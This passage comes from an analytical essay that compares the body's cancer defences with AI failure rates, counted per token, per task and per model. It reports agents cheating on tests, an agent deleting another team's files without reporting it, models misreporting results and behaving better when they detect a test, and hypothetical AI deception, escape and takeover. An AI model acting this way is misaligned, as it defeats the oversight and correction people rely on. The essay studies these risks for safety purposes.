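| Pancreatic cancer | 18% | 45% | about 37% |
| All British cancers | 29% | 64% | 42% |

The formula goes wrong in the last row mainly because environmental mutations are not spread evenly. Many occur together in the same lung cancers, while some other cancers have none. (The first two rows are not independent confirmation either, because the researchers used population data in estimating the shares of mutations.)

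Smoking shows how a modest share of mutations can lead to a large share of cases. Lawson and colleagues estimate that each year of life adds about as many mutations to cheek cells as smoking a pack a day for 2.8 years. By the age of 60, someone who has smoked a pack a day for 40 years would have as many mutations as a non-smoker of 74, and smoking would have caused only about 19% of them. But if the risk of mouth cancer rises with the fifth power of the number of mutations, this smoker's risk would be nearly three times that of a non-smoker of the same age. Avoiding tobacco would then prevent about two-thirds of the cases among such smokers. The real effect could be larger, since Lawson and colleagues also found evidence that smoking helps some mutant clones to spread.

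The share of preventable cases is more useful for judging the body than the share of random mutations. WHO's *Four in ten cancer cases could be prevented globally* (2026) links 37% of the new cases in 2022 to 30 preventable causes. A summary by France's Institut national du cancer (2026) gives 45.4% for men and 29.7% for women, and lists smoking and infections as the largest causes. The share in the United States is at least 40%. Removing 40% of American cases would reduce the average number of malignancies per life from 0.49 to about 0.30. Lifetime risk would fall to about 26%, and the cancer rate to one in 34 quadrillion cell divisions.

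Even if we knew exactly which cancers were preventable, we would still have to decide whether to count them as failures of the body's defences. Lungs did not evolve to withstand smoking, so it seems unfair to count a smoker's lung cancer as a full failure. But cells' defences exist partly to cope with damage, and most smokers never get lung cancer. We should exclude such cases when assessing a system's ordinary reliability and include them when predicting how it will perform in the world as it is. AI developers face the same choice when a user deliberately tricks a system into misbehaving.

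### Containment or a supply of defectors

Driver mutations are extremely common but deaths from cancer are much rarer, and an optimist can credit containment for the difference. By a rough estimate, only one driver mutation in 4.5 million in the oesophagus leads to a cancer. Lawson and colleagues found that the share of cells with driver mutations in the lining of the mouth rises steadily with age because new small clones keep appearing, but the largest clones grow slowly or stop growing. They consider the small size of these clones a major barrier to cancer.

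A pessimist will see a constant supply of defectors, any of which might eventually escape. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, another 2026 review, reports that mutant clones occupy less than 10% of the oesophageal lining in people in their twenties but up to 80% after age 60. Containment is weaker in some tissues. In blood, Lawson and colleagues found that the share of mutant cells and the size of the largest clone grow almost exponentially with age. *Sex and smoking bias in the selection of somatic mutations*, a study of healthy bladder tissue, notes that most mutant clones never become cancers but some are the first step towards one.

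The optimist better explains what usually happens within a human lifetime. But the ratio of 4.5 million to one exaggerates how good the body's defences are, because some driver mutations would have been harmless without them. NOTCH1 mutations are so common in healthy tissue that they account for much of the apparent success. The pessimist's argument is stronger for a system that has to run indefinitely, because the supply of mutant clones keeps growing.

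### A matching scale for AI

AI failures can be ranked in a similar way:

| AI systems | Example | Nearest event in the body |
|---|---|---|
| A bad disposition | Training leaves a system with a tendency to deceive | A cell with a driver mutation |
| A bad act in a test | An agent cheats on a trial task | A spreading clone in healthy tissue |
| A bad act in use | An agent deletes a customer's files, but a backup restores them | A cancer that never causes illness |
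| Harm done | An agent leaks medical records or loses people's savings | A diagnosed cancer |
| Irreversible harm | An agent causes deaths or takes control that nobody can take back | Death from cancer |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. Developers set up artificial tests to provoke bad behaviour, while a mutant clone spreads in real tissue. Some AI systems may behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so passing a test does not rule out a bad disposition. Biologists can now find a driver mutation by reading a cell's DNA, but developers have no equally reliable way to identify a disposition from an AI system's internal workings.

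A cancer diagnosis most resembles harm done. The tumour has usually damaged working tissue, and the patient often needs unpleasant treatment, but more than half of patients eventually die of something else. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is at about the same level, because it breached another company's systems but people were able to respond.

There are good reasons to dispute this placement in both directions. Many prostate and thyroid cancers found through screening would never have made the patient ill. These diagnoses are closer to a bad act caught before it does any harm, and counting them as harm makes the body look worse than it is. But many invasive cancers have already escaped the body's own controls by the time they are diagnosed, and would kill the patient without surgery or drugs. A pessimist who thinks nobody will be able to correct a powerful AI from outside could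 therefore count those diagnoses as irreversible harm.

Because of these differences, the cancer rate should be compared with how often AI systems cause real harm in use. Misbehaviour in tests is closer to mutant clones, which practically every healthy adult has by the thousands. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of its tests, that figure is not directly comparable with the 39% of people who get cancer, or with one malignancy in 20 quadrillion cell divisions.

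Better detection can also make an unchanged system look worse. Human skin contained just as many mutant clones before 2015, when biologists had barely begun to count them. AI developers who improve their tests will likewise find more bad acts and dispositions, even in systems that are no more dangerous than before.

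## How many losses can be survived

Two people who count failures the same way can still disagree about whether there are too many, because they have different ideas of what must survive. If only cells matter, the per-division rate is the right figure, and one malignancy in 20 quadrillion divisions is a trivial loss to a body that replaces 330 billion cells a day. If the body matters, lifetime risk is the right figure, because one malignancy may be fatal. If the species matters, neither figure is much use as long as enough people have children. Even if the roughly 6% of American women who develop cancer before 50 never had children, births would fall by only about 6%.

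### Success at the level of the species

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has used human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it didn't make this their main goal, and once people were clever enough they invented condoms. Training could likewise produce an AI that behaves well at first and pursues something else when it becomes more capable.

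Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replied that Soares was criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the score. He estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually turned animals against reproduction, he would expect to find traces of clever species that died out, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants' ancestors, and nobody has found any. He thinks evolution gave the brain several overlapping protections against this outcome. He says all of them will fail in many individuals, perhaps most, but calls that "completely irrelevant at the species level".

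Cannell was writing about minds, but the reasoning also applies to cancer. A tumour kills one body, but copies of that body's genes survive in its relatives. This standard is so permissive that even a lifetime cancer risk of 100% would count as success if the tumours came late enough.

The main objection came from a commenter called TekhneMakre, who pointed out that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, not the success of the species. Suppose that carriers of gene A have 1% more children than non-carriers, but everyone has 1% fewer children for every tenth of the population that carries it. Carriers always outbreed non-carriers, so the gene spreads until the whole species has it, and by then everyone has about 9% fewer children than before. With a stronger effect, the species would die out. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though the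 species would be better off with it.

Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole sets of genes and on groups. A gene that spreads by harming its group puts that group at a disadvantage, which favours defences such as those that suppress viral genes. *Moloch and multi-level selection* gives a human example in which selfish Spartans outcompete generous ones inside Sparta until their quarrelling generals lose a war and the tribe dies. Cannell added that the exact measure of success hardly matters, because humans have done well on any reasonable one.

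TekhneMakre has the stronger argument about biology. Selection among groups exists, but it is usually weak, because species go extinct far less often than individuals die. Bodies have good defences against cancer because selection has eliminated an enormous number of bodies. It has eliminated far fewer species, so the survival of humans so far is poor evidence that anything protects the species as a whole. Cannell's more modest point still stands, since a population can lose many of its members and survive.

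The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre came to think "misaligned" was the wrong word, because evolution has no goals, but still held that strong selection for one thing can create a mind that pursues another. Cannell argued that large populations are safer because individual differences average out, so a population can serve a goal well even if almost none of its members do. But he accepted that his analogy "breaks down" if one AI suddenly takes over, which he compared to a single medieval person conquering the world by magic. He put the chance that such a world would still suit human genes at between 50% and 90%, and agreed that this would be very dangerous.

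### An order that needs to lose only once

One commenter on Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* found cancer depressing because evolution still can't reliably stop it, but encouraging because animals have survived it. Animals have survived because when a tumour kills one body, others with many of the same genes live on.

The same person then used this to argue against Alexander's Gardener, the single power that was meant to end harmful competition. If all multicellular life formed one giant organism, it might fight tumours better than ordinary animals do, with a larger immune system and no energy wasted on rivals. But the first tumour to kill it would end multicellular life, because no other body would be left.

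Suppose the giant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer each year. Its chance of dying within a thousand years is then about 63%. Now suppose there are ten separate organisms, each ten times as likely to die in any year, and that the survivors can replace the dead before the next year begins. Life ends only if all ten die in the same year, and the chance of that is 1 in 10^20 a year. Ten mediocre defences are far safer than one excellent defence, provided that the deaths are independent. (Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so they might not be.)

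The calculation also assumes that a dying organism harms only itself. If each of the ten could kill all the others, having ten would be worse than having one. Alexander's supporters can therefore answer that several rival superintelligences would resemble several tumours that could each spread to everyone, rather than several bodies.

### When cancer leaves the body

Cancer almost never passes from one person to another. In *The devil is in the details*, Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues (2018) mention only rare cases in transplant patients with suppressed immune systems and a few in which a mother passed cancer to her fetus. Biologists have identified eleven cancers in other animals that spread when living cancer cells pass from one animal to another. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* (2024) reports them in bivalves (such as clams), dogs and Tasmanian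 devils (carnivorous marsupials).

The main contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils began in a single female, probably in the 1980s, and came to threaten the species. It spreads when devils bite each other and kills nearly every animal that catches it. The total population has fallen by 68%, and *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* (2020) describes this as the clearest documented case of cancer causing a population to decline.

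Early models predicted that a contagious cancer would drive Tasmanian devils extinct. But Epstein, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils*, reported that devils were surviving even where the disease had long been present, and that their genes were changing quickly in response. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, now think extinction is unlikely, though they don't expect the population to recover fully. The disease develops slowly, so an infected female can often breed once more before she dies. Some tumours shrink without treatment. Each case used to cause about 3.5 new ones and now causes about one. In one computer model, the devils still died out within a century in 21% of runs. Nobody yet knows how dangerous a second contagious cancer, first reported in 2016, will be.

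Rather than rely on evolution alone, conservationists breed Tasmanian devils in zoos and wildlife parks. They also established a population on Maria Island, which had neither devils nor the disease. If the cancer wiped out the wild population, they could use devils from these separate groups to start a new one.

A misaligned AI that copied itself onto other people's computers would be more like this disease than like an ordinary tumour. The devils' survival is only slightly reassuring. A 68% fall would reduce humanity from 8.2 billion people to 2.6 billion, and the devils evolved some resistance because so many of them died. The cancer also can't plan, and it kills slowly, which gave the devils time. A capable AI might deliberately stay hidden until it had spread too far to stop.

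### When an average is enough

*Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, offers a way to tell which losses people can survive. It calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI's decisions matters much, so that people need to care only about its average behaviour over a long period. The AI may do badly on a new kind of task, but its developers can train it on those mistakes before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions could be catastrophic, for instance if the AI seizes control of its own training.

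Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The most that one decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned AI, to at most roughly

ρ × k × √T.

If T becomes a hundred times as large, this limit becomes only ten times as large, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano can derive the limit only for simple learning problems, but he expects something similar to hold for the neural networks that developers use. The limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage an AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake, so it offers no protection if one decision could destroy everything.

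By this test, the loss of one person is low-stakes for the species, because one death among 8.2 billion makes almost no difference and selection slowly "retrains" the population. Most cell divisions are low-stakes for the body too, but a spreading tumour is high-stakes because the body may die before its defences can adapt.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might argue that one of its AI agents is low-stakes. The agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends out a written report, and the company resets the data centre. To be cautious, the paper assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be and that the errors may be part of a coordinated plan. The argument then depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster.

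Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and, on a cautious assumption, one in a thousand is bad. That makes about ten bad actions. The company has a comfortable margin if a disaster takes fifty, but a disaster is practically certain if it takes only one. Calabrese and Shibata's colon cells have a similar margin, because one failed pathway out of six does no harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where retraining would come too late and developers would need some guarantee that the AI wasn't pretending to be aligned.

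Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that nothing important can change quickly. AI could still ruin it in "a thousand tiny pieces" if people couldn't understand what each piece was doing. A low average failure rate is therefore reassuring only if people can recognise the failures.

### Learning from fatal mistakes

Natural selection improved the body's defences through a very large number of deaths. Suppose that in a species of 10,000 animals, an inherited variant saves one carrier in a hundred from dying of cancer before it can breed. If the variant starts in one animal and survives its first few generations, a simple model of selection predicts that it will take about 1,800 generations to spread to nearly the whole species. In that time, about 92,000 animals without the variant, nine times the population, will die of cancers it would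 have prevented. A more effective variant would spread faster, but about as many animals would die while it spread.

That is how much loss one improvement required in a lineage that survived. Biologists can measure cancer rates only in species that still exist. If other lineages grew too large for their cancer defences and died out, their fossils would rarely show why. Living species therefore make evolution look more dependable than it was. Even if only one lineage in ten had survived, every species biologists could measure would come from a lineage that did.

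Cannell admits that a similar bias affects his own argument, because nobody would be here to discuss it if intelligence had destroyed our ancestors. He argues that such failures are uncommon because we have found no ruins of earlier civilisations. A critic replied that intelligence itself may be rare, in which case there would be no ruins however often it proved fatal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty in aligning AI is the limited number of attempts. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people could work out how to align powerful AI if they had a hundred years and "unlimited retries". Instead, he argues, they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can study weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its developers, to appear only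 in stronger ones.

Joe Carlsmith replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that people can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over. He notes that the moon landing succeeded on the first try because engineers had practised under similar but less dangerous conditions, though he recognises that many people worry precisely because AI may not allow such practice. In a comment quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

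People also learn much more from each failure than natural selection does. Steven Byrnes (2025) observes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that evolution works only on problems that allow "an extraordinary amount of trial and error", because it doesn't understand what it is doing. Engineers can reject a bad design without building it. AI developers therefore don't need anything like 92,000 deaths for each improvement, but their small failures must resemble the large ones they are trying to prevent. If Yudkowsky is right that the worst problems appear late, developers will learn too little from even a long record of small failures.

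### Cell, body or species

Most AI failures today resemble the loss of a cell, because developers can switch off a misbehaving agent and retrain or replace it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) bases a strategy on this, arguing that developers could catch and correct misaligned models even if nobody knows how to align them reliably from the start. The AI systems are the expendable cells, and humanity is the body that survives their loss. The strategy works as long as a faulty system can't prevent its own removal.

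Humanity would be expendable, as a single cell is to a body, only if something else carried on what people value. Byrnes imagines a designer who made humans to spread their genes. If humans died out but their AI creations settled the galaxy, he says, her feelings about it would depend on what she wanted. Most people want humans to survive, so they can't treat humanity as expendable.

Comparing humanity with a species is more hopeful. Humanity consists of 8.2 billion people under many governments, and if one country had a terrible accident, the others could learn from it. If rival developers also run many AI systems, none strong enough to overpower the rest, a single failure need not be final. Cannell considers this more likely than a sudden takeover by one AI. But countries depend on one another more than animals of the same species usually do, because they increasingly share the same networks,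 banks and suppliers. A failure in one country could therefore spread much further than a tumour does.

In Yudkowsky's argument, humanity is more like a single body than a species. No second humanity could learn from the death of the first, and having billions of members doesn't protect against something that can kill them all. According to a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If such an AI couldn't, the comparison with a species would still be better.

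The right comparison depends on how powerful the AI is. Carlsmith links the first critical try to the point, if it ever comes, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before then, humanity can survive many failures, and average rates are informative. Afterwards, the relevant measure is the chance that a fatal failure ever happens, and the human body sets a poor standard for that. An American has a 17% risk of dying of cancer, but the species survives because other people live on. If humanity as a whole ran the same risk and was unlucky, no one would be left to try again.

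## What happens when AI failure rates are multiplied by use

An average failure rate is informative as long as people can survive individual failures, but they have to multiply it by the number of opportunities for failure. For the body, those opportunities are cell divisions. For AI, they could be tokens, actions, tasks or trained models, and counting trained models instead of tokens reduces the number by a factor of more than ten trillion.

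### Tokens, tasks and models

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies publish token counts because they charge by the token. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that other companies' software was sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, up 40% from three months earlier. At that pace, Google would take about seven months to reach ten quadrillion tokens, which is the number of cell divisions in a human life. Hale (2026), in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, puts China's use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day, a pace that would reach ten quadrillion in about ten weeks. Google says that a single model, Gemini 4 Neon, processed 100 trillion API tokens in the first 16 days after its release (EconoTimes, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100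 Trillion API Tokens*, 2026). A human body takes about ten months to carry out that many cell divisions.

But tokens don't correspond well to cell divisions, because most tokens are text the model has already read. When an agent works through a long task, its software resends the earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to models from dozens of developers. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a year of traffic and reports that 99% of the tokens agents used in October were input. Counting every token is like counting the divisions that produce red blood cells, which greatly increase the total but carry hardly any risk.

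The same data give a rough conversion between units. In the last full week of November the service handled 250 trillion tokens, and agents accounted for about 79% of that month's traffic. In October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, and the average agent conversation ran to 112 turns. If each turn is one request and each conversation is one task, the agents' exposure in that November week was roughly:

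| What is counted | Number in one week |
|---|---|
| Tokens read or written | 200 trillion |
| Tokens written | 2 trillion |
| Requests | 2.3 billion |
| Tasks | 20 million |
| New models added to the service | 13 |

One serious failure in that week would be a rate of one in 200 trillion or one in 13, depending on the row.

The best unit to count is the one in which a failure can start. A single token seldom harms anyone, but an agent's action can, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Agents on OpenRouter used a tool in 80% of their requests, so counting requests comes close to counting actions. Counting models makes sense for flaws that arise in training, because every copy of the model has them. Tasks are the most practical unit for comparing rates, because testers usually report the share of runs that go wrong, and a run is one attempt at a task.

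Tasks vary in length, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives a model more chances to take unwanted actions. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong. A task of 112 actions would then fail about once in 900 attempts, and a task of 10,000 actions about once in ten. A model can therefore fail at a larger share of its tasks as people give it longer ones, even if its reliability per action stays the same.

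### How often agents cheat in tests

The most useful public comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

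| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too wide to be due to chance, but the small differences near the top mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

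Different scenarios can also give very different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran the two Claude models on an unfinished benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan's results for the two were level. Fable's cheating was concentrated in two environments, and in some runs it misreported the numbers its own solution used. At first peralice thought those cases were errors by the automatic grader.

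Studies of AI failures generally have trouble detecting every case. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. Its researchers had an AI monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that its software found, but still describes its figures as a record of detections rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can register when an agent takes one. This makes the count much more dependable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

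A monitor's false alarms matter more as real failures become rarer. If a monitor wrongly flags one honest run in a thousand, a million runs produce about 1,000 false alarms. If those runs include one real failure and the monitor flags it too, people would have to check all the flagged runs to find it.

### Test rates and rates in use

Testers choose scenarios where cheating is possible and tempting, and many ordinary tasks offer no such opportunity. Multiplying GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate in tests by the number of tasks people give it is therefore not a sound way to estimate how often it cheats its users. If, for illustration, one real task in a hundred offered the opportunity and the agent cheated in 0.8% of those, it would cheat in 80 tasks out of a million. Finding the actual rate would require measuring it in real use.

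An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. When peralice added a line to one environment saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. OpenAI's safety document for its new models, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of test awareness than its predecessor and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but these findings are a reason to be particularly suspicious of its test results.

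Tests can also overstate how often agents fail. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a correct statement of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that agents often misjudge what a test is for and act on the wrong guess. On this evidence, a failure rate measured in tests may be too high or too low, and correcting it requires data from real use.

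Other agents can also change the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a record of their teammates' work that contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 32% if the record had been empty. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on its surroundings, and a company that tests its agents one at a time may learn little about how they behave in teams.

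Developers learn about failures from real use, but turning them into a rate is hard. OpenAI found new kinds of failure when a few of its staff used a model built for long tasks. It paused access because its tests before deployment had missed these failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that there will always be some failures that appear only under the full range of real use, and looks for them in how users respond to a model.

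The largest public collection of such failures in this report is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and grades them with an AI classifier. About 41% involved no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% a real cost to fix, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post them. Nobody knows how many tasks the same users' agents completed without trouble, or how many failures went unreported, so the collection gives some indication of how severe failures are but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

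### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send it billions a day. A model could pass every test and still fail daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to estimate what will happen on the large scale from what happens on the small one. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. They instead measured how close each query came to producing a bad answer:

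1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries that users will send.
2. Find each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can draw many answers to the same query and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, they can calculate its probability from the model directly.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
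4. Extend the trend among those ten to larger numbers of queries.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the riskiest one in n queries has a score of at least ψ, then among the highest scores

log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants that they fit to the top ten. In plainer terms, write the riskiest query's probability as 1 in 10^x. Every time the number of queries grows tenfold, x shrinks by the same proportion.

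Suppose that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer and the riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exponent x has dropped from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, so the forecast keeps removing a quarter:

| Number of queries | Exponent x | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
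| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

A developer who saw no bad answers among the first 1,000 queries would therefore still have reason to expect some among a million. The forecast can also be used to calculate the chance of at least one bad answer overall, by combining the chances for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this overall chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad answer.

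They first tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones. In a second experiment, they generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method again forecast better than the simpler one, although multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

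The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but the extrapolation that matters most, from 1,000 queries to a billion, is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, and it might, but a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries were sampled. They assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Forecasting is also harder for agents, because a harmful task may take hundreds of actions and has no single piece of text whose probability anyone could calculate.

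OpenAI has since begun to address the assumption about similar queries. Hsu and Arnesen write that the company is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among its methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Measuring the gap should make forecasts of common failures more trustworthy, but it helps much less with a failure that has never happened in tests or real use.

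### A billion tasks a day

Suppose an AI service completes a billion tasks a day, about one for every user of Google's Gemini app, and one task in a million fails. The service is then 99.9999% reliable and fails 1,000 times a day.

The requirement is far stricter for a failure that must never happen. This service would complete a trillion tasks in less than three years. If people will accept a 1% chance of even one such failure in those trillion tasks, the compounding formula gives a permitted rate of about 10^−14 per task, or one failure in 100 trillion tasks.

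Proving such a rate by testing is impractical. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in T tests is about e^(−pT). For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so pT must be at least 3. If p is 10^−14, that requires 3 × 10^14 tests without a failure, which would take about 820 years at a billion tests a day. The testers would need 300 times as many tasks as the deployment they were trying to protect, regardless of the deployment's size.

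Even after a trillion tasks without a failure, the same calculation shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below three in a trillion. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next trillion tasks would be 95%.

Biologists could measure the cancer rate by counting people who had already fallen ill, so they never had to establish it in advance. AI developers could measure the rate of catastrophic failures this way only by letting them happen.

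| Event | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats, per test run | 1 in 125 |
| The same, per token | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| A malignancy, per stem-cell division | 1 in 12 trillion |
| The strict target above, per task | 1 in 100 trillion |
| A malignancy, per cell division | 1 in 20 quadrillion |

The second row assumes that a test run uses nearly ten million tokens, the average for an agent task on OpenRouter. Counting failures per token instead of per run makes the agent look nearly ten million times as reliable. The strict target allows a failure rate 200 times the body's cancer rate per cell division but only an eighth of its rate per stem-cell division.

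Developers can support a claim of a very low failure rate without running 300 trillion tests by combining safeguards. If a serious failure requires three safeguards to fail on the same task, and each fails in one task out of 46,000, all three would fail together about once in 100 trillion tasks. Showing that one safeguard is this reliable takes about 140,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. But, as with the body's layers of control, the calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently, which testing them one at a time cannot confirm.

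### Severity and correction

Agents cheat in tests trillions of times as often as cells turn malignant, which could be a reason for pessimism. But cheating in a test is closer to a mutant clone than to a cancer, because tests usually measure agents before reviewers, access limits and backups can stop them or undo the damage.

Minor and major failures may share a cause, which is also a problem for optimists who dismiss cheating as harmless. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. Cawley (2026) quotes the same concern in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

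What decides the matter is the share of failures that are disastrous and that nobody can correct. Take the service with a billion tasks and 1,000 failures a day, and suppose it runs at that level for a century:

| Share of failures that are irreversible disasters | Chance of at least one disaster in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.4% |

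The failure rate is one in a million in every row, but the outlook ranges from near-certain disaster to a risk many people would accept. Neither the body's low failure rate nor the agents' high one shows which row applies. Optimists have to show that people can detect and reverse nearly all failures, while pessimists have to show that some will be impossible to correct.

The right row may also change over time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm. AI use is also rising. OpenRouter's traffic grew 25-fold in a year, though partly because requests became longer. If the number of tasks grew that fast, developers would have to cut the failure rate to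 a twenty-fifth of its previous level each year to keep the number of failures constant. An adult body doesn't face this problem because it replaces about the same number of cells each year.

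## Whether failures come one at a time or together

Like the calculation for combined safeguards, the compounding formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. If they aren't independent, the per-division rate still gives an average of 0.49 malignancies per life, but it doesn't determine how many people get one. If nobody got more than one, 49 people in 100 would get cancer. If all of a body's divisions went wrong together or not at all, about one person in 20 quadrillion would get cancer, with ten quadrillion malignancies.

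Cancers occur independently enough for the formula to work. American case counts for a single year, which don't depend on the formula, imply about 0.5 cancers per person over a lifetime. The formula converts this to a lifetime risk of roughly 40%, very near the measured figure. No comparable check exists for AI systems, and there are good reasons to expect their failures to cluster.

### One average, three outcomes

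Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI system, and each copy has a one in a million chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether the copies fail independently or together.

If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a day is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The chance of ten or more is about one in 9 million, and a mass failure is practically impossible. Now suppose that all the copies share one flaw, and that whatever triggers it reaches all of them. Each day there is a one in a million chance that every copy fails, and otherwise none does. This is a common-cause failure. Between these extremes, the company might run 1,000 versions with 1,000 copies each, where the copies of a version fail together:

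| How the copies fail | Chance of any failure in a day | Copies that fail when it happens |
|---|---|---|
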